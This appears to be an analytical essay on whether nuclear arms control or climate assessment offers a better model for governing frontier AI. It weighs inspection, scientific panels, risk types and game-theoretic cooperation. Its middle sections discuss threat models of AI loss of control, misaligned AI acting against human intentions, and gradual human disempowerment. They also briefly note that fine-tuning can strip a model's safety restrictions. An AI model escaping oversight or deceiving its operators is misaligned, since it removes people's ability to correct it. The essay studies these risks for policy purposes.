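# Nuclear arms control and climate assessment as models for governing frontier AI risk

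## What the nuclear and climate models are

Nuclear arms control is the set of treaties, agencies and inspections through which states limit nuclear weapons and check on one another. The climate regime consists of a scientific panel that reports on the state of research and separate agreements in which states undertake to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. Since 2023, company executives, scholars and heads of government have held up one or the other as a model for governing frontier AI, usually by naming a single institution, as in an "IAEA for AI" (International Atomic Energy Agency) or an "IPCC for AI" (Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change).

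Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that run on them. Developers train such a model by running a learning procedure over very large amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Outsiders can in principle observe it because it requires chips, buildings and electricity. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. They fit in a computer file, and anyone who copies the file has the model without repeating the training. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, and companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose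 models.

### The nuclear regime

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, rests on a bargain. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept their arsenals and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return gained access to civilian nuclear technology. McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that governments took about 25 years after the first bombs to negotiate the treaty and bring it into force. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

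US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the UN General Assembly in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, and it came into being in 1957, before the NPT. Its statute gives it the tasks of promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy and ensuring, as far as it can, that this use does not serve military ends. The historian Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks and to draw public attention away from the bomb. The agency's inspectors visit power plants, research reactors and other civilian sites in states without nuclear weapons to check that nobody has moved material into a weapons programme. Since the NPT came into force, its non-nuclear members have had a legal duty to accept these inspections.

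Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear arsenals through a series of treaties with each other, and the IAEA does not count their warheads. The SALT agreement of 1972 froze the number of long-range missile launchers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of ground-launched missiles. START, signed in 1991, cut long-range arsenals, and New START, signed in 2010, capped them at a lower level. Each side monitored the other by satellite and, from the INF Treaty onwards, sent inspectors to the other's bases.

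Little of this second structure remains. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) relayed reports of a six-month handshake deal to do nothing drastic, but *Садитесь, тройка!*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, finds the two countries without a treaty on arsenals, a tacit understanding or a negotiation for the first time since the 1970s. A few Cold War accords on avoiding accidental war remain, but they don't limit weapons. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their declaration contains neither dates nor mechanisms, according to Rotativo's *Una guerra nuclear no puede ganarse, firman China, EU y Rusia* (2026). Recommending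 the nuclear model for AI in late 2026 therefore means recommending a regime that still inspects civilian material but no longer limits the two largest arsenals.

### The climate regime

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988. It does no research of its own. Scientists from many countries read the published work on climate change, judge how far it supports each conclusion, and write assessment reports, whose summaries governments then approve. The panel has no power to limit anyone's emissions. Its admirers and critics agree on this description. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that opposes copying the panel for AI, describes it in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* as a body that periodically synthesises existing literature to inform climate policy.

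States act on climate change through agreements separate from the IPCC. In 1992, two years after the IPCC's first report, they adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. A framework convention sets aims and procedures and leaves specific duties to later agreements. This one commits its members to prevent dangerous interference with the climate but does not limit any member's emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced that approach with pledges that every party sets for itself. Under both, governments calculate and report their own emissions, and outside experts review the reports. The IPCC does not administer any of these agreements. Negotiators use its findings but decide for themselves what to conclude from them.

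### An IAEA or an IPCC for AI

The nuclear proposal came first, in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, cited the IAEA to the US Senate as a precedent for regulating a new technology. That month he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean AI systems far more capable than humans in most fields, and thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert level in most domains within ten years. They proposed that an international authority oversee any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely models were deployed and set how securely they had to be guarded. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find such projects. Companies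 could begin by following the requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then adopt them. Developers below the threshold would not need licences or audits.

OpenAI's proposed authority would inspect the leading developers. The IAEA's compulsory inspections instead apply to states that have given up nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers face nothing comparable. The treaties between America and Russia, in which the two strongest powers opened their bases to each other, are a closer nuclear precedent. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also suggested that the leading developers might agree to hold the growth of AI capability to a fixed rate per year. This would be a limit on the technology itself, and the IAEA has never had the task of negotiating such a limit.

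The climate proposal followed in October 2023, shortly before a summit on AI safety in Britain. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made it in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). They argued that lawmakers did not yet understand which AI models existed, what those models could do, or where they might be in three years. An independent panel of computer scientists could tell them. The panel would not do primary research or propose policies, so it would avoid the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role.

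Eight days later, a longer list of authors, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published the plan's design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). Their panel would confine itself to safety and security, have its own stable funding, and avoid acquiring regulatory authority. It would also protect companies' intellectual property so that they would share information with it in detail. This differs from the IPCC, which works mainly from published research, because a few firms hold much of the information a panel on frontier AI needs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon asked for an IPCC-like body as well, as IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported. At the close of the British summit, Prime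 Minister Rishi Sunak announced that like-minded governments would set up an advisory panel modelled on the IPCC.

Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that the climate model should displace the nuclear one in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, which they wrote for Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, a month after OpenAI's post. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do, but they saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk, and they thought that talk of extinction drew attention from harms already under way. They also argued that AI is harder to control. A bomb requires plutonium, highly enriched uranium or other special materials, which are hard to make and leave traces that inspectors can measure, whereas AI is general-purpose software that spreads easily, especially when developers publish it openly. Afina and Lewis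 concluded that IAEA-style verification would not work and that an international agency for AI should draw inspiration from the IPCC. For the release of AI products, they looked to national regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration.

Röhrlich weakens part of this contrast. In her account, most disputes over nuclear proliferation were about where the line between peaceful and dangerous use lay, and governments had to negotiate that line because the technology did not determine it. She also thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of the bomb, since several of the people who built the early nuclear order believed they could not stop it. The argument about materials holds up better, though it applies more strongly to finished models than to training. Copying a file leaves no radioactive trace, but training a frontier model still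 takes a great many chips in a large building.

Both proposals have since moved beyond opinion pieces. On the climate side, the UN now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 scientists from 37 countries, which published a preliminary report in July 2026. On the nuclear side, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) in September 2026. In it, 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).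 The appeal is not binding and names no thresholds, and neither the United States nor China had signed it at its launch. In Paris on 9 November, governments and AI companies also promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents, according to an Agence France-Presse dispatch cited in Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026).

### What researchers draw from the nuclear case

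*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain to discuss AI, and sorts them by the problem they address. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that pairs AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" or "nonproliferation". She then read titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up the reference lists of the works she chose. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, in which she included Cold War rivalry. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued only for extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

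One group of studies examines how societies first tried to control nuclear technology, mainly between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the early 1950s. Its central case is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to place all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. One study concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

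Works on international security borrow ideas from nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors adapt mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals could sabotage their AI infrastructure. Scholars in this group mostly avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Several compare advanced chips to uranium, as a scarce physical input that governments can track. However, chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and the nuclear field has no equivalent to the release of trained model weights.

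The "IAEA for AI" appears most often in the literature on international institutions, and Hatz finds that most analyses of it stress its limits. They cite the agency's trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development, the leading role of private companies, and the lack of a consensus on AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Many authors conclude that no single institution will serve as a template, and propose mixtures of the IAEA, the IPCC and others. A newer group of works on domestic safety regulation is more optimistic. These works examine the rules for nuclear power plants, which require operators to show in advance that risks stay below a set level, along with liability law and the reporting of accidents and near misses.

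Hatz's main finding is that an analogy can be useful even when the two fields are not very similar. In the 43 works she read, the nuclear case provides concepts for describing rivalry, including the ways in which AI rivalry is different. It also provides warnings, and here the differences help, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Finally, it widens the range of measures that people will discuss seriously, since statesmen did once consider handing the bomb to an international authority. Authors who think the analogy worthless have little reason to write a paper that draws lessons from it, so her selection of works can show how people use the comparison but not how many experts reject it. The usefulness of the analogy also does not show that any particular proposal would work.

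### Assessing, agreeing and monitoring

An "IAEA for AI" would check whether particular parties have kept their commitments, while an "IPCC for AI" would assess what is known about a danger in general. The IPCC cannot discover that a government has cheated on its emissions, and IAEA inspectors do not determine how many warheads would make a war unsurvivable. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Trager, 2024) lists the IPCC among the models for a commission on frontier AI, and the IAEA among the models for a different kind of organisation, along with the international civil aviation and anti-money-laundering bodies.

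Governments, not either body, make the commitments in treaties. Each field therefore has three jobs to fill, and a fair comparison covers all three.

| Job | Nuclear weapons | Climate | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing: what is known about the danger | Governments' own laboratories and intelligence services; a UN committee on radiation effects since 1955 | IPCC, since 1988 | UN scientific panel, preliminary report in 2026 |
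| Agreeing: what each party must do | NPT; US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties until 2026 | Framework convention, Kyoto, Paris | Voluntary pledges; no treaty limits on frontier models |
| Monitoring: whether parties do it | IAEA for civilian material; each power's satellites and inspectors for the other's weapons | National emissions reports with expert review | No international inspectorate |

On this view, Afina and Lewis's argument supports a weaker conclusion than its title. If inspectors cannot verify anything about AI, an agreement on AI will be hard to police, and a scientific panel would not solve that problem because it would not carry out inspections. Their case for a panel and OpenAI's case for inspection each stand on their own merits. Inspection would still require someone to decide, on evidence that governments accept, where the threshold for inspection should lie.

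The two fields also took up these jobs in a different order. In climate policy, assessment came first and the convention followed within four years. In the nuclear field, the IAEA existed for 13 years before the NPT took effect. Until then it could inspect only the reactors and materials that particular governments had agreed to submit, often as a condition of buying them. It received its broad mandate only when the treaty created a general duty for it to check. For AI, the UN panel does assessment and the Nordic appeal proposes an inspector, but governments have not yet agreed on the duties that an inspector would enforce.

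## Single catastrophes and accumulating harms: sorting AI risks

The duties governments could usefully agree on for AI depend on how the harm comes about. Single-event harm comes from one act or accident that an identifiable actor could cause alone. The standard case is a nuclear strike, which one government can order. Accumulating harm is the sum of many contributions, none of them decisive. The standard case is climate change, which no single power station or airline causes and no country could end by itself. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who described nuclear weapons as a military technology in the hands of a few powerful actors and climate change as the sum of small effects from everyone's choices.

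Four questions help classify an AI risk. Can one actor cause the harm alone? If so, an agreement has to bind everyone capable of causing it, because a single defector could do so. Does the harm require a countable object, as a nuclear strike requires a warhead? Inspectors need something to look for. Is the harm reversible? If not, the rules have to prevent it. Is the dangerous use separable from the beneficial one? If so, states can give up the dangerous use and keep the beneficial one, as the NPT's non-nuclear members forgo weapons but can run civilian reactors.

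### Seven risks against the four tests

A single group could use AI to design and release a pathogen or to shut down a country's power grid. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, see a common pattern in the misuse of AI, which is that one motivated actor could do what used to take a team of experts. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them, could also begin with one developer and one model, though it could instead happen slowly, with no single actor responsible. A state can gain a military advantage through AI on its own, but the danger depends on how its rivals respond. No single actor can make public information unreliable or replace most workers. A firm that lays off its translators, for example, adds a little to a process that would continue without it. Power could become concentrated suddenly, if a small group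 used AI to stage a coup, or gradually, if wealth and influence shifted to a few companies over decades.

Nuclear inspectors count missiles and kilograms of enriched uranium. Climate negotiators can add up countries' carbon dioxide emissions and divide the cuts between them, because a tonne has the same warming effect wherever it comes from. AI regulators have less to count. The best candidate is the large training run, which would be a useful thing to inspect for loss of control if that risk comes from the most capable models. A biological weapon requires a physical pathogen, but AI's contribution is advice from a model stored as a file. AI-run cyberattacks are entirely software, and so is much of military AI, which is spread through drones, planning systems and intelligence work.

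Slower harms have to be tracked with statistics rather than by counting objects. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests tracking labour's share of national output, the proportion of widely consumed content that humans made, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems take. These measures could inform a scientific panel, but nobody can convert one into another, so AI has no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide for dividing up obligations.

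Grey and Segerie separate catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of humanity but allow eventual recovery, from existential ones, after which humanity could never recover its full potential. An engineered pandemic might be either, and nobody could recall the pathogen. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) counts the use of AI for biological or cyber attacks among its "one-way doors", along with autonomous agents that pursue the wrong goals. This seems too strong for cyberattacks, because operators can usually restore systems and replace equipment, although people may die in a blackout first. A military lead lasts until rivals catch up, but nobody can undo a war it sets off. Governments can compensate or retrain displaced workers, and people can learn to distrust fake videos, so the damage to jobs and information is at least partly reversible. Concentrated power is harder to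 reverse because the people who hold it can block the remedies.

The same AI model often does both useful and dangerous work. Kasirzadeh cites Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, whose researchers tested whether drug-discovery methods could produce toxic compounds similar to the nerve agent VX. In biology, useful and dangerous uses can still be separated to some extent, since few legitimate users need help making a virus more contagious and a developer can refuse such requests. In cybersecurity, an engineer who wants to repair a flaw asks the same questions as an intruder. Armies use the same planning and analysis tools as companies, and propagandists use the same writing tools as everyone else. The ability to work without supervision adds to the risk of losing control of AI, but it is also part of what customers pay for. Job displacement can't be separated from the savings to employers, because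 those savings come from workers' lost wages. Companies may gain power through AI simply by selling products that people want.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh argues that accumulating harms from AI can also lead to catastrophe, rather than remaining ordinary social problems. Her "decisive" hypothesis is the usual picture of existential risk from AI, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

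She compares the two by tracing how a disturbance would spread through the economy, politics and the military. On the decisive path, the disturbance comes from one source that can reach almost every part of society, and each resource the AI system acquires makes the next easier to acquire. On the accumulative path, many ordinary AI systems do local damage that spreads through particular sectors. The sectors then make one another worse, and society becomes less able to correct itself.

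Kasirzadeh illustrates the slow path with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, forgeries have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer believe anything they hear, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The attack passes the test for a single event, but an inspector who prevented it would have removed only the trigger, and the next shock could still have brought the society down.

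Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic supports her point about how fast a shock can spread, but it is weaker evidence for irreversible collapse, because the world's economies recovered. The second objection is that nobody can predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. She takes this as a reason to monitor them for early warnings, but does not say how to set the thresholds that would count as a warning.

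For decisive risks she recommends central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and emergency plans. For accumulative risks she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. She likens the accumulation of these risks to that of greenhouse gases but does not propose a body like the IPCC. Her network would monitor continuously, which the IPCC does not do.

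### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow catastrophe that needs no trigger. They assume that economies, cultures and states now serve human preferences fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. They also assume that two forces keep these systems serving people. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work, which gives the people who run them a reason to look after everyone else. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. States that live on oil revenue, by contrast, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies dependent on human labour have also committed genocide, so the need for workers provides minimal protection at most.

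They then argue that people lose this hold once AI does the work, because firms that keep humans in charge of every decision will lose to firms that do not, and wages will shrink as a share of the economy. A critic writing in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, agrees about wages but points out that people would still own the capital. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn, governments can tax them. A few owners might end up with nearly everything, but humans as a group would not have lost control. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that the remedy is political, since people will still be able to vote and regulate. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this reply, arguing that citizens who live on redistributed AI profits depend on the state just when the state stops depending on their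 taxes.

The fourth premise is that AI systems will follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. The clearest example is cultural. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one even if it had no human followers left. The critic finds this persuasive but still expects people to reject such ideas, because people will hold the money and will copy those who visibly do well. That depends on people noticing the damage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, shows why the damage may be hard to measure. Relying on an assistant's judgement is not harmful in itself, but it becomes disempowering if it distorts someone's view of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not truly their own.

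The next premise is that failures spread between the three systems, as when tobacco companies used their money to influence both legislators and public attitudes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh consider only feedback that makes matters worse. People organise against technologies that threaten them, from the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, to the American screenwriters who demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a uniform global decline unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer the point about protest by arguing that AI surveillance and policing could stop unrest before it has any effect. Jedlička also says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so his examples make resistance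 likely but don't show that it will succeed.

The last premise is that people would permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. The critic finds this the weakest step, because the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming and agree to prevent it, and a gradual process would leave time to respond. The critic's rough guess is that the disempowerment of all humans, with AI that does what its makers intend, is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise sets the demanding condition that people must lose their influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Delegating decisions does not meet this condition if people can still change the objectives and the rules.

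*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) supports the pessimists with a mathematical model. As AI stops depending on humans, its gains from trading with them fall to zero. Institutions then protect people only while the AI's remaining dependence plus its losses from a conflict exceed the share of resources that humans need. Economic growth does not help, because an AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to share the proceeds. The critic could answer that such an AI is already misaligned, but the model also covers a few people who control the AI and don't care about everyone else, which is the outcome the critic considers more likely. The model therefore makes a stronger case for how most people could lose their bargaining power than for how everyone could.

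### Hard cases

Some parts of the climate may change abruptly once warming passes a threshold. For example, the Atlantic currents that help to warm Europe might weaken sharply within decades. No single country's emissions would cause that, so it would still be an accumulating harm even if it arrived suddenly. The speed of the final stage is therefore a poor guide to the kind of agreement that could prevent it. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) similarly treats the atomic bomb as a reasonable metaphor for a few vast, centralised training projects, but compares the spread of AI into many hands to climate change, with self-interested individuals adding to the risk until a sudden shift demands global action.

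Nuclear weapons also caused a diffuse harm, the fallout from tests. By the early 1960s the nuclear powers had exploded hundreds of bombs above ground, and the wind had spread radioactive material around the world. Nobody could trace a particular cancer to a particular test, but arms control still provided the remedy. In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up all but underground tests. They could do so because few countries were testing weapons and others could detect each explosion. Nuclear arms control can therefore be a model for governing an accumulating harm if its sources are few and easy to detect. For AI, rules for the handful of companies whose models produce much of the world's synthetic media might achieve more than rules for their millions of users.

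Loss of control might also develop gradually, without anyone noticing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this gradual form as unintentional, with many agents and no single defining event, and places much of the risk management downstream, in how society absorbs AI and meets people's needs. In an intermediate case, a single company might hand more and more decisions to AI systems and discover only in a crisis that its staff can no longer override them. Inspectors could identify the company and visit its site, but no event would alert them. Routine tests of whether people can still stop the systems, like the safety inspections at a nuclear power plant, would suit this case better than a rule that applies only after an incident.

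Releasing model weights also mixes the two kinds of harm. One developer can publish them in a single act, but the consequences depend on what many other people do with them. Those people can cheaply remove a model's safety restrictions by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on data of their choice (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Controls modeled on nuclear arms control could therefore apply to the decision to publish. After publication, governments can only prepare for what people might do with the model.

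### The general-purpose objection

Hatz lists several authors who reject nuclear models because AI is a general-purpose technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives the objection in full. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the atom's most important political use is the bomb, whereas most uses of AI are commercial. Like Afina and Lewis, the article finds no AI counterpart to bomb materials, and it doubts that advanced chips can serve as one. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of chips to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Even an old and crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The article favors working through standards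 bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Defenders of the nuclear model reply that only the most dangerous capabilities need limits and everyday uses could remain unrestricted. The Chemical Weapons Convention already works this way, banning toxic chemicals as weapons but letting the chemical industry operate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that frontier training is physical, scarce and expensive, so international rules could concentrate on five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

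Those figures contradict the claim that nobody can withhold anything, but not the commentators' further point that freely available models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough for most military and criminal purposes. A limit on the frontier holds back a dangerous capability only until cheaper models acquire it. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, therefore proposes that societies use this interval, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to strengthen their defences. The commentators also concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, making AI's strategic value all-or-nothing, like the bomb's. The general-purpose objection is therefore weakest for the risk of losing control over a few very large projects.

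In the table, the nuclear model means agreed limits with inspection, and the climate model means a scientific panel plus pledges that governments set for themselves.

| Risk | Nuclear model | Climate model | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted biological weapons | Partly fits | Does not fit | One group could cause irreversible harm, but AI's contribution is advice that spreads as a file |
| Large cyberattacks | Partly fits | Does not fit | One group is enough, but there is no object to count and defenders need the same skills |
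| Loss of control over one very capable system | Fits while training needs large data centres | Does not fit | Few developers, visible sites and no second chance |
| Loss of control through many small delegations | Does not fit | Partly fits | A panel could track the trend, but no common unit exists for pledges |
| Military advantage | Partly fits | Does not fit | Few rivals, who could accept mutual limits, but the software sits inside many ordinary systems |
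| Erosion of reliable information | Does not fit, except for rules on a few large developers | Partly fits | Millions of contributors and no agreed measure of the harm |
| Job displacement | Does not fit | Partly fits | Statistics can track it, but the benefit and the harm are the same act, and much of the remedy is national |
| Concentration of power | Partly fits a sudden seizure | Partly fits a slow drift | The governments that would make the commitments might themselves gain the power |

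## Global public goods and mutual security: the cooperation problems

Governments can agree that a danger is real and still fail to act on it, because the choice that is best for each of them may leave all of them worse off. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes several versions of this problem. In climate policy, countries hesitate to pay for a benefit they could get for free, while in nuclear arms control, rivals hesitate to limit their weapons because the other side might not. An agreement that solves one of these problems may not help with the other, so which model suits AI depends partly on which problem AI poses.

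### Paying for a shared benefit

A global public good benefits every country, including those that did not help pay for it. Suppose ten countries can each spend 1 on a measure, such as closing coal plants, that gives every country a benefit of 0.3. A country that acts alone loses 0.7. If all ten act, each receives 3, for a net gain of 2. A country that stays out while the other nine act receives 2.7 and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, each country is 0.7 better off if it does not act. If all ten follow that reasoning, nobody acts and each forgoes the gain of 2.

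A treaty solves only part of the problem. If four countries act together, each receives 1.2 at a cost of 1 and so gains 0.2, while three acting together would lose 0.1 each. The economist Scott Barrett used models of this kind to study which treaties hold without an outside enforcer. In this example, a treaty of four holds because if one member left, the other three would have no reason to continue, and the leaver would get nothing instead of 0.2. A treaty of five does not hold, because a member could leave and still receive 1.2 from the other four at no cost. The ten countries together therefore gain 8 out of a possible 20, and most of that goes to the six outside the treaty.

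A free rider in this example leaves each of the others 0.3 worse off. They may resent it, but they are in no danger and do not protect themselves by burning more coal. Climate agreements can survive a good deal of free riding. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, for example, and the other parties went ahead without it.

### Restraint between two rivals

Suppose two rivals can each build a weapon, and both promise not to. If both keep the promise, each gets a payoff of 3. If one builds in secret while the other keeps its promise, the builder gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both build, each gets 2, since neither has gained an advantage and both have spent money and added to the danger. Without inspection, each side does better by building, whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

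Inspection makes cheating less attractive because a rival that detects it will build too, leaving the cheat with 2 instead of 4. If *p* is the probability of detection, cheating is worth 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 2*p*, on average, and restraint is worth 3. Restraint is therefore at least as good as cheating when *p* is at least one half. Inspectors do not need to catch every violation, but they must detect violations early enough for the other side to catch up. If a few months' lead were decisive, detection after a year would not deter cheating.

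Some rivals do not want to cheat and build only out of fear. They are in an assurance game, in which each side does best if neither builds and worst if it alone holds back. Suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to each side, building alone 3, building together 2 and restraining alone 0. If a party believes the other will hold back with probability *q*, restraint is worth 4*q* on average and building is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. The party should therefore hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure the other will.

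| One side | The other side | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 3 | 4 |
| Builds | Restrains | 4 | 3 |
| Builds | Builds | 2 | 2 |
| Restrains | Builds | 1 | 0 |

Hotlines, visits and regular meetings can be enough for cooperation in an assurance game, because they raise each side's confidence in the other. They achieve little in a prisoner's dilemma, where a party that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by cheating. Governments seldom know which situation they are in. During the Cold War, each superpower said it was arming only out of fear, while suspecting the other of wanting to win.

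### Total effort and the least careful party

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorts global public goods by how countries' contributions combine. Some depend on total effort. The climate responds to the sum of all emissions, so a large cut in one country can make up for a small one elsewhere. Others depend on the country that does least. Smallpox could return to any country as long as it circulated in one, so vaccinators had to pursue it to the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977. Still others, such as deflecting an asteroid, require only one good effort, which a single rich country might pay for out of self-interest.

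When the least careful party sets the outcome, the difficulty is trust rather than free riding. Suppose ten countries each decide whether to spend 1, and each receives 3 if all ten do and nothing otherwise. A country that trusts the rest has no reason to stay out, because it would lose the benefit too. But if it acts and another country doesn't, it loses 1. If the other nine each act independently with the same probability, that probability must exceed about 89 per cent for the country to expect a gain from acting. With only one other country, the threshold is about 33 per cent. A hazard of this kind is therefore much easier to manage among a few parties than among many.

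The remedy also differs. Punishing a country that lacks the means to act achieves nothing, so helping it can be in other countries' interest. From 1991, the United States paid to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union because poorly guarded material there endangered Americans.

Slow harms from AI, such as job displacement and the spread of unreliable information, resemble the total-effort problem. Preventing the release of a dangerous model's weights depends on the least careful developer, because one developer can publish them even if all the others refuse. Loss of control may work the same way if one badly run project is enough to cause it. Research on how to control AI systems is closer to the asteroid case, since one laboratory could find a method that all can use, although careless laboratories would still have to adopt it.

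### The security dilemma

Countries that want only safety can still end up in an arms race, as the political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). When a state arms to protect itself, it often makes its neighbours less safe. They arm in response, and all of them are worse off although none intended to attack. Jervis argued that the severity of this dilemma depends on whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on whether attack is easier than defence. A fortress cannot be used to invade, so building one frightens neighbours less than building tanks. The dilemma is most dangerous when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

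AI does badly on the first of these conditions. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads the American side in talks with China on AI, said that the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). But a model that is good at finding flaws in American software can also find them in Chinese software, so Beijing has little reason to regard it as defensive. It is less clear whether AI favours the attacker, because defenders can use the same model to repair their systems first.

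Some measures are easier to recognise as defensive. Methods for testing whether a model will deceive its operators, or for stopping one that misbehaves, add little to anyone's ability to attack. Rivals can share these methods with less risk than sharing models, though detailed test results may also reveal how capable a model is.

### A race, a shared danger, or both

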